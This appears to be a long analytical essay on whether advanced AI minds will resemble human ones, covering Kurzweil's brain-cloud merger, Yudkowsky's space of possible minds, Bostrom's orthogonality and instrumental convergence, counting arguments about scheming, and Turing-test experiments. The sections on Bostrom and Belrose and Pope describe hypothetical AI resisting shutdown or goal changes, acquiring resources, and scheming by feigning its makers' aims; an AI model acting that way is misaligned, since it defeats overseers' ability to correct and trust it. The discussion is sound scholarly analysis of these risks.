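A machine that is hard to understand may still resemble us, since people can't explain how they recognize a friend's face either. But engineers who don't know how a network solves a problem can't claim to have given it the brain's method, which weakens the argument from design. The network may have arrived at that method by itself, and someone would have to compare the inner workings of the network and the brain to find out. Kurzweil also says that researchers devised the first artificial networks before they knew in any detail how biological ones are organized.

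Kurzweil also concedes in the 2001 essay that many of our goals, perhaps most, concern our bodies, such as feeding them, protecting them and making them attractive. He thinks a mind without a body would soon become depressed, so he expects machines to have bodies. Some of these bodies would exist only in virtual reality, and others would be swarms of microscopic robots. It is hard to see why a mind in a swarm would care about food or looking attractive.

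In the same essay, Kurzweil writes that the most advanced minds would appear to people without enhancements as "transcendent servants", but that looking after those people would take up only a trivial part of the minds' intellectual power. He offers this as reassurance, but it also means that nearly all of their thinking would be about something else.

Kurzweil's account implies that a machine separate from people would differ from them in its abilities, its speed, the way it learns and perhaps its body. His argument that machine intelligence will be human in kind therefore depends largely on his third reason, that the machine will not be separate from people.

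### Joining the neocortex to the cloud

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil forecasts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex to the cloud, where simulated neurons would act as further layers of their own brains. He expects the nonbiological part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by then, and the whole mind to expand many millions of times by 2045. AI would then be an extension of people rather than a separate competitor.

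He expects the extra layers to make new kinds of thought possible. He told O'Keefe that the last time our ancestors gained more neocortex, it made language, art and science possible. He thinks our 300 million modules now limit us, and that adults have to forget things to make room for new ones. Someone doing a difficult search could instead borrow a billion or ten billion modules from the cloud for a few seconds.

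Kurzweil proposes connecting brains to computers with nanobots, robots the size of blood cells. In his 2001 essay, people inject or swallow billions of them, and the nanobots travel through the brain's capillaries and settle beside neurons. They can detect when a neuron fires, make it fire or stop it from firing, and they communicate by radio. They could therefore relay a signal between two previously unconnected neurons or send it to a computer outside the skull.

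In *celebrating*, Kurzweil rules out "one thin pipe" between the brain and a machine, and wants nonbiological intelligence in billions of places in the brain. The number of contacts matters because a thin pipe would work like a very fast telephone, leaving the person and the machine separate. Billions of contacts make a single mind more plausible. The brain's two halves, which normally act as one, communicate through a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres.

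### Brain implants and the timetable

Kurzweil dates the merger more clearly than any other part of his argument. In Scientific American in 2008, he forecast that neural implants would improve people's sensory experiences, memory and thinking in the 2020s. By then, implants had already reduced the tremors of Parkinson's disease and given deaf people some hearing, and a chip had let a paralysed stroke patient move a cursor.

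In late 2026, with just over three years of the decade left, brain implants are still mostly for people with a medical need. Experimental implants let some paralysed people control a cursor, type or produce speech through a computer. But a healthy person can't get an implant that improves memory or thinking, and nobody has built a nanobot that can do what Kurzweil describes. His 2024 forecast that simple brain–computer interfaces will affect daily life as smartphones do now has a later deadline, around the middle of the 2030s.

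The most densely wired implants in human use have on the order of a thousand electrodes, and reaching a billion would take a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings. If the number doubled every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil gives for computing power per dollar, this would take about 27 years, until the early 2050s. Even 200 million electrodes, to match the link between the brain's two halves, would take until about 2050. To reach a billion by the end of 2039, the number would have to double every eight months. There is little reason to expect electrodes to improve as fast as chips, because each new implant has to be safe in living tissue and go through patient trials.

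Kurzweil could answer that nanobots would replace surgical implants altogether, so electrode counts are a poor guide to future progress, much as vacuum tubes were a poor guide to transistors. That is possible, but his forecast would then depend on a technology whose exponential improvement has not yet begun.

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil also writes that people will engineer these interfaces with the aid of superhuman AI. This may answer the doubt about timing, but it creates a difficulty for the argument that machine intelligence will be human in kind. If superhuman AI has to exist before the merger can happen, it will already have abilities, methods and perhaps goals of its own by the time anyone connects to it, so the merger can't be what makes it human.

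### Persons as patterns

Kurzweil's view of what a person is allows him to call a mostly nonbiological mind human. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes himself as a "patternist", someone who regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality. He argues that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks but their organization persists. He compares himself to the shape that water makes as it flows around rocks in a stream, a shape that can last for years although the water is always changing.

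Patternism resembles functionalism, but it explains what makes someone the same person over time rather than what makes a mental state a pain. It holds that a person's identity depends on a pattern, so the material doesn't matter. Kurzweil asks his readers to imagine that surgeons replace a few of his neurons with electronic equivalents. He behaves as before, and his friends agree that he is still Ray. The surgeons continue, region by region, until no biological neurons are left. Ray never seemed to become someone else along the way, so the nonbiological Ray at the end would seem to be the same man.

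Kurzweil raises the main objection to this himself. Suppose someone scans him in his sleep and builds a perfect copy. The copy has his pattern, but if he woke to hear that his old body was no longer needed, he would object, because he would still be there. Having his pattern is therefore not enough to be him. If someone made the copy and then destroyed the original, the result would be the same as after gradual replacement, with a new Ray and no old one, so gradual replacement would also be the end of him. Yet his body replaces its particles all the time, and he doesn't think he keeps dying. Kurzweil leaves this puzzle unsolved in the essay.

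Patternism might show that someone in 2045 is still Ray Kurzweil, but that would not show that his mind still works like a human one. In the thought experiment, surgeons replace parts with ones that do exactly the same thing, so the pattern stays the same, whereas in the merger people add thousands of times more capacity in order to change the pattern. Kurzweil can reply that patterns also change as children grow up, and that a child and the adult she becomes are the same person. That is a good reply about identity, but two stages of one life can be continuous without being much alike, as a caterpillar and a butterfly are.

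### What the larger part would be like

If the nonbiological part of a mind has a thousand times the capacity of the biological part, the brain supplies only about 0.1 percent of the whole. The character of the combined mind would then depend mostly on the nonbiological part. If the nonbiological layers in the cloud work like the neocortex and learn from the person's own life, the result could be a vastly larger human mind. If they are an AI that engineers designed and trained for other purposes, the result would mostly resemble that AI. Kurzweil therefore can't conclude that the merged mind is human unless he already knows that the machine part is humanlike, which the merger was supposed to ensure.

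The machine part's speed makes this worse. If it thought ten million times faster than the brain, in line with Kurzweil's figure for electronic circuits, one second for the brain would be like almost four months for the machine part. The real gap would be smaller, since a computer may need many cycles to do what a group of neurons does in one. But even at a thousand times the brain's speed, the machine part would have the equivalent of a quarter of an hour to think for every second the brain had.

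The best defence of the merger is that the part of a mind with the most capacity need not be the part in control. Small circuits deep in the brain make people hungry, and the much larger neocortex then plans lunch. A person's brain might likewise supply the wishes while the cloud works out how to satisfy them. This holds only if the larger part has no competing aims and does not overrule the smaller one. The neocortex is a discouraging precedent, since people can go on hunger strike. As Fourmilab describes it, the neocortex has wired itself into the older brain and can override responses that are automatic in a reptile.

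People would also choose their own enhancements. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that people will have a million choices, as they do with apps, rather than a single yes-or-no decision. Everyone would use some of them, such as cautious improvements to memory, while others would attract only the adventurous. Most people would presumably refuse an enhancement that made them cold to their children, so these choices should protect some of what they value about being human. That protection would weaken over time, because earlier enhancements would already have changed the mind making each later choice.

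At the end of his Scientific American article, Kurzweil asks how a human brain enhanced a millionfold by implants would differ from an AI that was based on the brain and then enhanced. He seems to think they wouldn't differ. But if the two are indistinguishable, starting from a living person makes no difference to the result, and his argument still depends on whether engineers will base AI on the brain.

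Kurzweil has another argument that doesn't depend on how the machine part works. He writes that nonbiological intelligence "should still be considered human" because it derives entirely from our human-machine civilization. The premise is true, but a pocket calculator also derives entirely from human civilization, and it isn't human. Kurzweil's own history of the universe provides a better counterexample. He divides it into six epochs, each of which uses the products of the one before: physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. Brains derive from DNA, but a brain is not a kind of DNA. If the pattern continues, the merger should produce something as new as brains once were.

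Kurzweil's best reply is to redefine "human." In *The Singularity Is Near*, he argues that critics who fear that something essential will disappear are thinking of today's machines, whereas future technology will match and then exceed the best human traits in subtlety. He writes that one trait will remain unequivocally human, which is that our species "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach" beyond its current limits. People remained human when they took up writing, spectacles and calculators, and on this view someone who extends their neocortex into the cloud is doing the same thing.

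Kurzweil's reply has some force against anyone who thinks human nature is fixed, but it also makes his claim much easier to satisfy. An artificial mind with alien methods and wants could be just as eager to extend its reach, so that trait doesn't distinguish human minds from others. If Kurzweil adds that the mind must descend from our species, then almost any mind that people build or turn into will qualify, however it reasons and whatever it wants. He is very likely right that the future will be human in that sense, but someone could agree with him about this and still disagree about how advanced minds will work.

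## The argument that most possible minds are unlike ours

Kurzweil's argument depends on engineers basing AI on the brain, but they might find another design that works as well or better. A machine could then equal or surpass people without having a mind like theirs. Several writers expect this because they think human minds are a very small part of the range of possible minds.

### From Sloman's survey to Yudkowsky's map

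The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, argued that researchers should compare many kinds of mind instead of looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. The science writer Philip Ball (2022) writes that Sloman wanted this work to draw on what people had learned about animals and computers. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, describes the project as listing what different minds can do and then explaining those abilities by the programs behind them. Sloman expected the space to have gaps, so minds would not form a smooth scale.

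In later work, Sloman paired this space of designs with a "niche space" of requirements that a design might have to meet. He didn't expect a niche to have a single right design, since living things succeed with many. Insects, birds and bats all fly, for example, but their wings are very different. A shared niche can also make different designs more alike. Sharks and dolphins, for instance, have similar shapes because both swim fast. For the same reason, a machine that has to do a person's job in a person's office might come to resemble people in some ways.

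Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, used the idea as a warning. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), he draws a map on which all human minds fit inside a tiny dot. Human minds are this similar because humans reproduce sexually. Every child gets a mixture of two people's genes, so an organ as complex as the brain develops reliably only if nearly everyone has the same genes for building it. Around the dot, he draws smarter minds that we would still recognize as people, then whatever those minds might grow into, and then all other possible minds.

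Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. People and petunias at least have common ancestors, and their cells still use nearly the same molecular machine, ATP synthase, after two billion years. Two AI programs need not share any parts. He therefore compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, and considers it a trick question to ask what AIs in general will do.

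The argument can be stated in three steps:

1. Human minds are alike because people share one evolved brain design.
2. An artificial mind need not have that design.
3. So anyone who expects an artificial mind to have human traits, without a reason based on how it works, is projecting human nature onto it.

Yudkowsky illustrates projection with the old science-fiction magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently didn't consider whether a giant insect would too.

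The argument implies only that people who expect advanced AI to have human traits need to give reasons. Kurzweil does give reasons, even if they are weak. The argument doesn't imply that advanced AI will be alien. Yudkowsky himself warns against claiming that all minds do something or that none do, and this warning also applies to the claim that every artificial mind will be unlike ours.

### Intelligence and goals

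The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same reasoning to motives in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but someone who saw their brains side by side might not know which was whose. An intelligent alien would be less like us, but because it would have evolved, it might well care about food, injury or its young, whereas an AI need not care about any of these.

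Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A chess program shows how the same skill could serve different goals. The procedure that searches for winning moves will search equally well for losing ones if a programmer reverses the sign of the score. Bostrom's own examples are superintelligences whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi or make paperclips.

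He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis is about which minds are logically possible, and some of those may be hard to build.

Elsewhere in the paper, though, Bostrom writes that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This is reasonable if programmers have to write the goal themselves, because they can define pi in a few lines and nobody can define kindness. It is less convincing for a network that learns from human writing, since nobody writes its goals directly. Bostrom also accepts that a close copy of a human brain might inherit human motives, although he warns that copying or enhancing it could corrupt them.

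### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them and behave alike in some ways, even if their goals are very different.

Suppose a superintelligence has only one goal, to calculate digits of pi. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to protect itself. If someone gave it a different goal, it would calculate fewer digits, so it has a reason to prevent that too. It would also benefit from greater intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy for building computers. To an outside observer, its behavior would resemble that of an ambitious person who tries to stay alive, hold on to their values, learn, and acquire good tools and wealth.

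The machine would resemble that person in its plans more than in its motives. People usually value their own lives for their own sake, whereas the machine would value its survival only as a means of calculating pi. If it had backup copies, it might not mind losing one. Bostrom therefore dislikes the word "drives", which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for these tendencies. He notes that most people have a good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

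The machine might also continue long after a person would stop. Bostrom imagines one that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to keep checking the count, as long as it had nothing better to do. He expects exceptions, for example where rivals have already taken the resources, or where an agent has reliable advisers and so has little need to learn more itself.

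If Bostrom is right, even a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would have reasons to expand its abilities. Kurzweil, however, treats the urge to do so as unequivocally human.

### Whether a superintelligence would revise its goals

Many people find it hard to believe that a brilliant mind could devote itself to making paperclips. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have developed this doubt into an argument. They argue that a case for AI being dangerous changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through if it claims both that AI will surpass people at everything and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The first claim needs a broad meaning, which includes the ability to think about whether a goal is worth having, while the second needs a narrow one, which covers only finding means to given ends.

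Bostrom had already defended the narrow meaning of "intelligence". He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be an excellent planner. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests replacing "intelligence" with "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality". But a definition doesn't fully answer Müller and Cannon, who can still ask whether a mind with only this narrow skill could surpass people at science or politics.

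A better reply is that a mind can think about its goals without giving them up. It has to decide whether to change a goal using standards that come from what it already wants. A machine that wants only paperclips would keep that goal, because it would expect changing it to lead to fewer paperclips.

People sometimes change what they value. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't yet like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love it. He explains that this person may already want to become someone who loves their child. Human values are also unclear and partly inconsistent, which gives people plenty to revise. A trained machine with a similar mixture of goals might revise them too, so orthogonality probably holds less well for it than for a machine with a single clear goal. But the objection doesn't imply that the revised goals would be human ones.

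### What training leaves open

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the argument to machines that people train instead of programming by hand. Training rewards a machine for performing well, but many different sets of inner drives could produce the same performance. According to the book's website, there are "many ways to perform well in training", so an AI could pursue something other than what it was trained for. They conclude that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it.

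*Singin' the Android Blues*, in First Things, quotes a simple example of this that Yudkowsky used in 2008. In it, engineers train a network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then build a powerful AI that tries to produce whatever the network classifies as a smile. The network might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. The AI could then fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys, even though the network had classified every training photograph correctly.

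Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a critical reply, objects that their book relies on extended metaphors like this one and offers no empirically testable theory.

Experiments suggest that training can fail to settle which goal an AI learns, and that engineers can sometimes fix this with a small change to the training. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When the experimenters moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to go to the coin. A contributor to the online discussion of counting arguments cites this result as evidence that training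 can produce intended goals. But the experimenters had to notice the ambiguity before they could fix it, which would be harder if an AI's behaviour differed from what they intended only in situations they couldn't set up.

### Kelly's and Shanahan's alien minds

The American technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) also expects artificial minds to be alien, but he rejects the idea of a ladder of intelligence with superhuman AI at the top. He thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly expects progress in AI to produce many new kinds of mind, just as the first aircraft flew in a way unknown in nature, with fixed wings and propellers.

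Kelly argues that no single machine will surpass people at everything, because a design that is good at one task must do less well at another. General-purpose language models have since made this less convincing, because one model can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, often better than earlier software built for just one of those jobs. His point that minds don't sit on a single ladder also proves less than he thinks. Even if no single scale can rank a squirrel against a parrot, one mind could still beat another at every task that matters.

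He also believes that only brain-like living tissue will produce very humanlike thought. He accepts that any computer could imitate human thinking given unlimited time and memory, but says that the material matters greatly in real time. This is a fair objection to imitations that run too slowly, but it would not apply to a computer fast enough to keep up with a brain.

Murray Shanahan, a British professor of cognitive robotics, has suggested comparing minds by how humanlike they are and how much capacity they have for consciousness. These can vary separately, so a machine might behave just like a person without having any experiences, while an octopus might have rich experiences despite having little in common with us. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) asks how consciousness is distributed across the whole range of possible minds, including those of alien life and those that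 could have evolved but never did. His scheme allows for conscious minds that people might not recognize as minds.

Shanahan's *Satori Before Singularity* (2012) describes a possible mind unlike ours. Films usually show AI as a kind servant or a ruthless rival, both of which he regards as human stereotypes. People distinguish how things seem from how they are, which leads some to worry that everything might be an illusion and also produces a sharp division between the self and the world. Shanahan suggests that an advanced AI without our biological history might overcome that division. He considers the fear of one's own extinction a sign of this division, so his imagined AI might not fear death.

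These writers agree that artificial minds could be very unlike ours but disagree about whether that is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own aims. Bostrom is more cautious, saying designers can't assume this won't happen. Shanahan would take any such risk seriously but thinks there are other possibilities to consider. Kelly calls a takeover by superhuman AI a myth and considers an AI's alienness its "chief asset", because problems that human thinking can't solve may need another kind of thinking.

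Their disagreement is largely about power and goals. An alien mind that could only predict the weather would be harmless, while a very powerful mind might threaten everyone even if its ambitions were thoroughly human. Bostrom could also reply that Shanahan's fearless AI might still resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goals afterwards.

### Counting possible minds

Yudkowsky supports his warning by considering minds whose design fits into a trillion bits. A program can be written as a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so there are 1,024 strings of ten bits, and the number of strings of a trillion bits is about 301 billion digits long. Most of these strings would not be minds, but even a tiny fraction of them would be an enormous number.

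The space of possible minds is so large that strange minds are very likely possible, but its size doesn't show which minds people will build. Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible programs, about a million, and only 16 of them are humanlike. If someone chose a program at random, the chance of a humanlike one would be 1 in 65,536. If builders chose from the same set but were a million times more likely to choose each humanlike program than each of the others, the chance would be about 94 percent.

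Even the word "most" is unclear in this argument. Yampolskiy shows that there are infinitely many possible minds by imagining a mind with a favourite number, then a copy whose favourite is the next number, and so on. The same method gives infinitely many humanlike minds, since a humanlike mind could have any number as its favourite. If there are infinitely many minds of both kinds, nobody can say which kind is more common without deciding how much weight to give each mind.

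*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle's edge. The chance is one third if "at random" means choosing the line's two ends on the edge, one half if it means choosing a point along a radius for the line to cross at right angles, and one quarter if it means choosing the line's midpoint anywhere in the circle. Nobody can say which answer is right without knowing how the line was drawn.

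### Belrose and Pope's criticism

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope tested this kind of reasoning against real networks in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were challenging a report by Joe Carlsmith about scheming, where an AI pretends to share its makers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. Carlsmith had argued that people should take scheming seriously because many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it perform well honestly.

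Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers, counting numbers such as 0007, and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to fill in a table that gives each pair one of those sums, right or wrong. Researchers trained a network on just 992 of the pairs. More than 10^430,000,000 of the possible tables are right about all 992, and nearly all of these are wrong about almost every other pair. Yet the trained network also got new sums right.

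Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many of these lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 percent on new examples. Ordinary training reached a good network despite the many bad ones nearby, so it clearly did not select at random.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a trained AI would store its goal separately, as a chess program has a separate score. They argue that this is inefficient, because the rest of the system has to be ready to serve goals it will never have. They expect training to produce many habits suited to particular situations, which people may or may not choose to describe as a goal. If they are right, engineers can't simply swap one goal for another and keep the same intelligence, though the idea of two independent axes suggests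 they could. Orthogonality could still be true as a claim about what is possible.

Several people replied that Belrose and Pope had counted tables of answers when they should have counted settings of a network's weights, which are what training adjusts. Many settings can produce the same answers, and simple rules tend to have more such settings.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Each sum takes about 14 bits to store, so a program that memorizes the 992 training answers needs about 14,000 specific bits. A program that uses the ordinary rule for addition might need only 4,000. In both cases the rest of the memory can contain anything, because the program never reads it. Among programs of equal length, those that add would therefore outnumber those that memorize by about 2^10,000 to one. Counting programs thus gives the right prediction here, although counting tables does not.

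The corrected count favours whatever can be specified in the fewest bits, and human values are probably not simple. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI* (2026), cites a standard weighting with a similar effect, which gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Gyges uses this to show that outcomes in a vast space need not be equally likely. But the same weighting would favour a simple goal such as calculating pi over all the things people care about, so it gives no particular reason to expect a humanlike mind.

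Another reply is that success at addition proves little about scheming. A network that adds can't make plans, whereas an AI that understood it was in training could give the right answers so that it could pursue almost any goal afterwards. Belrose and Pope answer that small changes in a network's input tend to produce small changes in its behaviour, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on a subtle cue. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. But if counting is a bad reason to expect schemers, the probability of getting one has to be estimated from other evidence, and a few general tendencies of networks can't justify so small a figure.

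### What weights the choice

In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one commenter argues that the counting argument can't be dismissed so easily, because friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing a mind. The post's author replies that of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet most animals that clever have legs. Evolution selected for moving around, and legs are a good way to do it. The author still accepts counting as some evidence, but gives a count less weight the further it is from how people train AI.

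Gyges argues that people who build AI start from systems they already have, change them a little at a time, and train them mostly on data that people produced, so they are not drawing from all possible minds. Gyges concludes that researchers can study the minds within reach without surveying all the others, but not that AI will be safe or ordinary, since crabs also exist and have very different goals from ours. This is a good answer to "vanishingly unlikely", a phrase that makes sense only if someone has a probability for each kind of mind. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's original warning, which was only against assuming that a machine would be like us.

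Buyers also affect which artificial minds get built, and they may want some that resemble ours and some that don't. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Kelly writes that people want self-driving cars partly because the cars won't drive like humans, who are easily distracted. He expects some human traits to be common among artificial minds, just as bilateral symmetry is common among animals, but thinks the most valuable machines will think in ways that people can't. Passengers would probably still want to give the car directions in ordinary language, so a company could make money from a machine that combines humanlike speech with a way of driving unlike anything in nature.

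## The argument from body, emotion and experience

Mitch Kapor, who bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, thinks having a body is the basis of human thought. People who survey all possible minds tend to treat it as one feature among many. If Kapor is right, a machine that has learned about life only from text will lack much of what people know, and a clever questioner should be able to tell it from a person. Both men wrote down their reasons in 2002, long before any machine could test them.

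### The Turing test and the wager

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, basing it on a parlour game. A man and a woman in another room answer written questions, the man pretends to be the woman, and the questioner must say which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often as before. In most modern versions, a judge chats by text with a machine and a person and must identify the person. Many of these tests last five minutes, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that Turing's five-minute figure came from a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from his standard for passing.

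*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out detailed rules for the bet because Turing did not specify the length of the interviews or the skill of the judges. A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member chooses three judges and three human foils. The foils compete with the machine to seem human, and the judges must not know them. Each judge interviews the machine and each foil by text for two hours apiece, so a trial includes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials. The machine and the foils may all invent their life stories.

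To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the three foils. Even a machine that the judges couldn't tell from the foils might fail because two foils happened to rank higher. But Kurzweil can call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money, and he wins the bet if a machine passes any of them.

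The bet still appears to be open in late 2026. According to Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kurzweil has already rejected one claim of success. In 2014, the organizers of a Turing test announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. In October 2025, forecasters answering a Metaculus question from Barnett (2020) gave an 85 percent chance that a machine will pass the bet's test in time.

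### Kapor's case and Dreyfus's

Kapor (2002) argues in *Why I Think I Will Win* that a computer can't have human experiences because it has no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness. People have bodies, learn by perceiving and acting on their surroundings, and have feelings that shape what they are able to think. Kapor thinks a computer will therefore fail against "a smart judge bent on exposing it" who asks about such experiences. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning a television quiz, because those depend on remembering facts.

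Kapor also disputes Kurzweil's expectation that machines would get their knowledge by reading. He argues that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning is a layer on top. Most of what people know about moving, perceiving and feeling is tacit, meaning that they use it without putting it into words. A machine can't get that knowledge by reading if nobody has written it down.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a related argument thirty years earlier in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Many AI researchers at the time were trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that much of human intelligence is skill, and that skilled people don't work by following rules. Someone who knows what a chair is knows how to sit on one, which depends on having a body that gets tired and bends in the right places. A programmer who tried to write all this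 down as rules would also need rules about when to apply each rule, then more rules for those, without end.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to neural networks, which have no hand-written rules, but Dreyfus had another objection to them. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart argued that a network can generalize from the same examples in many different ways. The game-playing AI, for example, learned to go right instead of going to the coin. The brothers thought a network would generalize as people do only if it shared our needs, emotions and kind of body. Dreyfus therefore thought a machine could have all the right information and still learn the wrong lesson from it, whereas Kapor doubts that it would have the information.

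Kapor's argument has a weak point, because the human foils also have to answer in text. Knowledge too tacit for anyone to put into words therefore can't help a judge tell them from the machine. A judge could still expose the machine by asking about things people can explain when asked but rarely write down. For example, most people could say, after a moment's thought, which parts of their body they would use to open a heavy door while carrying two cups of coffee, but few have ever written about it.

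### Kurzweil's reply

*Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002) accepts that people are embodied and repeats Kurzweil's prediction that machines will have bodies too. But a body helps only if it gives a machine the relevant experiences. A warehouse robot, for example, moves around and bumps into things but never gets hungry or catches a cold.

Kurzweil agrees that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning. He calls perceiving and responding to emotion the most complex thing people do, and expects engineers to make it the primary target of brain reverse engineering. Kapor had objected that scientists knew almost nothing about how the brain interacts with the hormones that regulate emotion. Kurzweil replies that the hormone system is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information. That should make it easier to model, though a system that carries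 little information can still have large effects.

He considers tacit knowledge Kapor's most compelling argument. He answers that machines with bodies will learn by dealing with people directly and will be able to observe a massive amount of human interaction online. This concedes that reading is not enough. The answer may also be incomplete, since children learn by handling things as well as by watching people.

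Kurzweil replies to Kapor's point that people are conscious by saying that the word "conscious" covers both a performance and a feeling. A machine performs consciousness if it can build a model of itself, reflect on it and talk about it sensibly. The Turing test doesn't measure whether the machine feels anything, which is a separate question about what Kurzweil calls "the ultimate ontological reality". In the statement of their bet that he and Kapor published, Kurzweil adds that any objective test for subjective experience relies on philosophical assumptions. He still expects people to treat machines that pass the Turing test as conscious, because the machines will get angry if people don't, but he describes this as a political prediction.

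Kurzweil is right that the test measures only performance, but this doesn't answer Kapor's claim that a machine without feelings would perform badly. His claim has to be tested by seeing whether a machine can talk convincingly about pain, love or a walk in the rain without having experienced them.

### Experiments with human judges

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence so far, some of it first released in 2025. In the main experiments, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, played 1,023 games.

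Some of the language models received little more than an instruction to convince the judge that they were human and some background facts about the test and recent news. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran a fifteen-minute version with a newer model, GPT-5.

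| Machine | Persona prompt | Time limit | Games in which the judge chose the machine as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
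| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

A judge who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time. With the persona prompt, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human much more often than they chose the actual person. Without the persona, they were right more than 60 percent of the time. So these models can pass as human when given a human character to play, but not reliably without one. The persona may also have made the task easier, since short, vague answers are plausible from a shy nineteen-year-old.

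Kapor expected judges to expose a machine by asking about human experience. In half of the five-minute games, judges asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, but questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Judges did better when they typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest that human experiences are fairly easy for models to imitate because their training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. The judges chose their own questions, so the better judges may have preferred the stranger ones. Even so, if lacking a body were a serious handicap in conversation, questions about human experiences should have worked better.

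The same thing happened in Finnish, a language with much less training text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people each compare the written answers of another person and ChatGPT 5.2. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judgements based on signs of a body in a particular place were right as often as they were wrong, although there were only 14 of them. Judgements that took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human were right only 2 times out of 23. With only 36 final verdicts, the experiment could have missed an ability to be right about two-thirds of the time.

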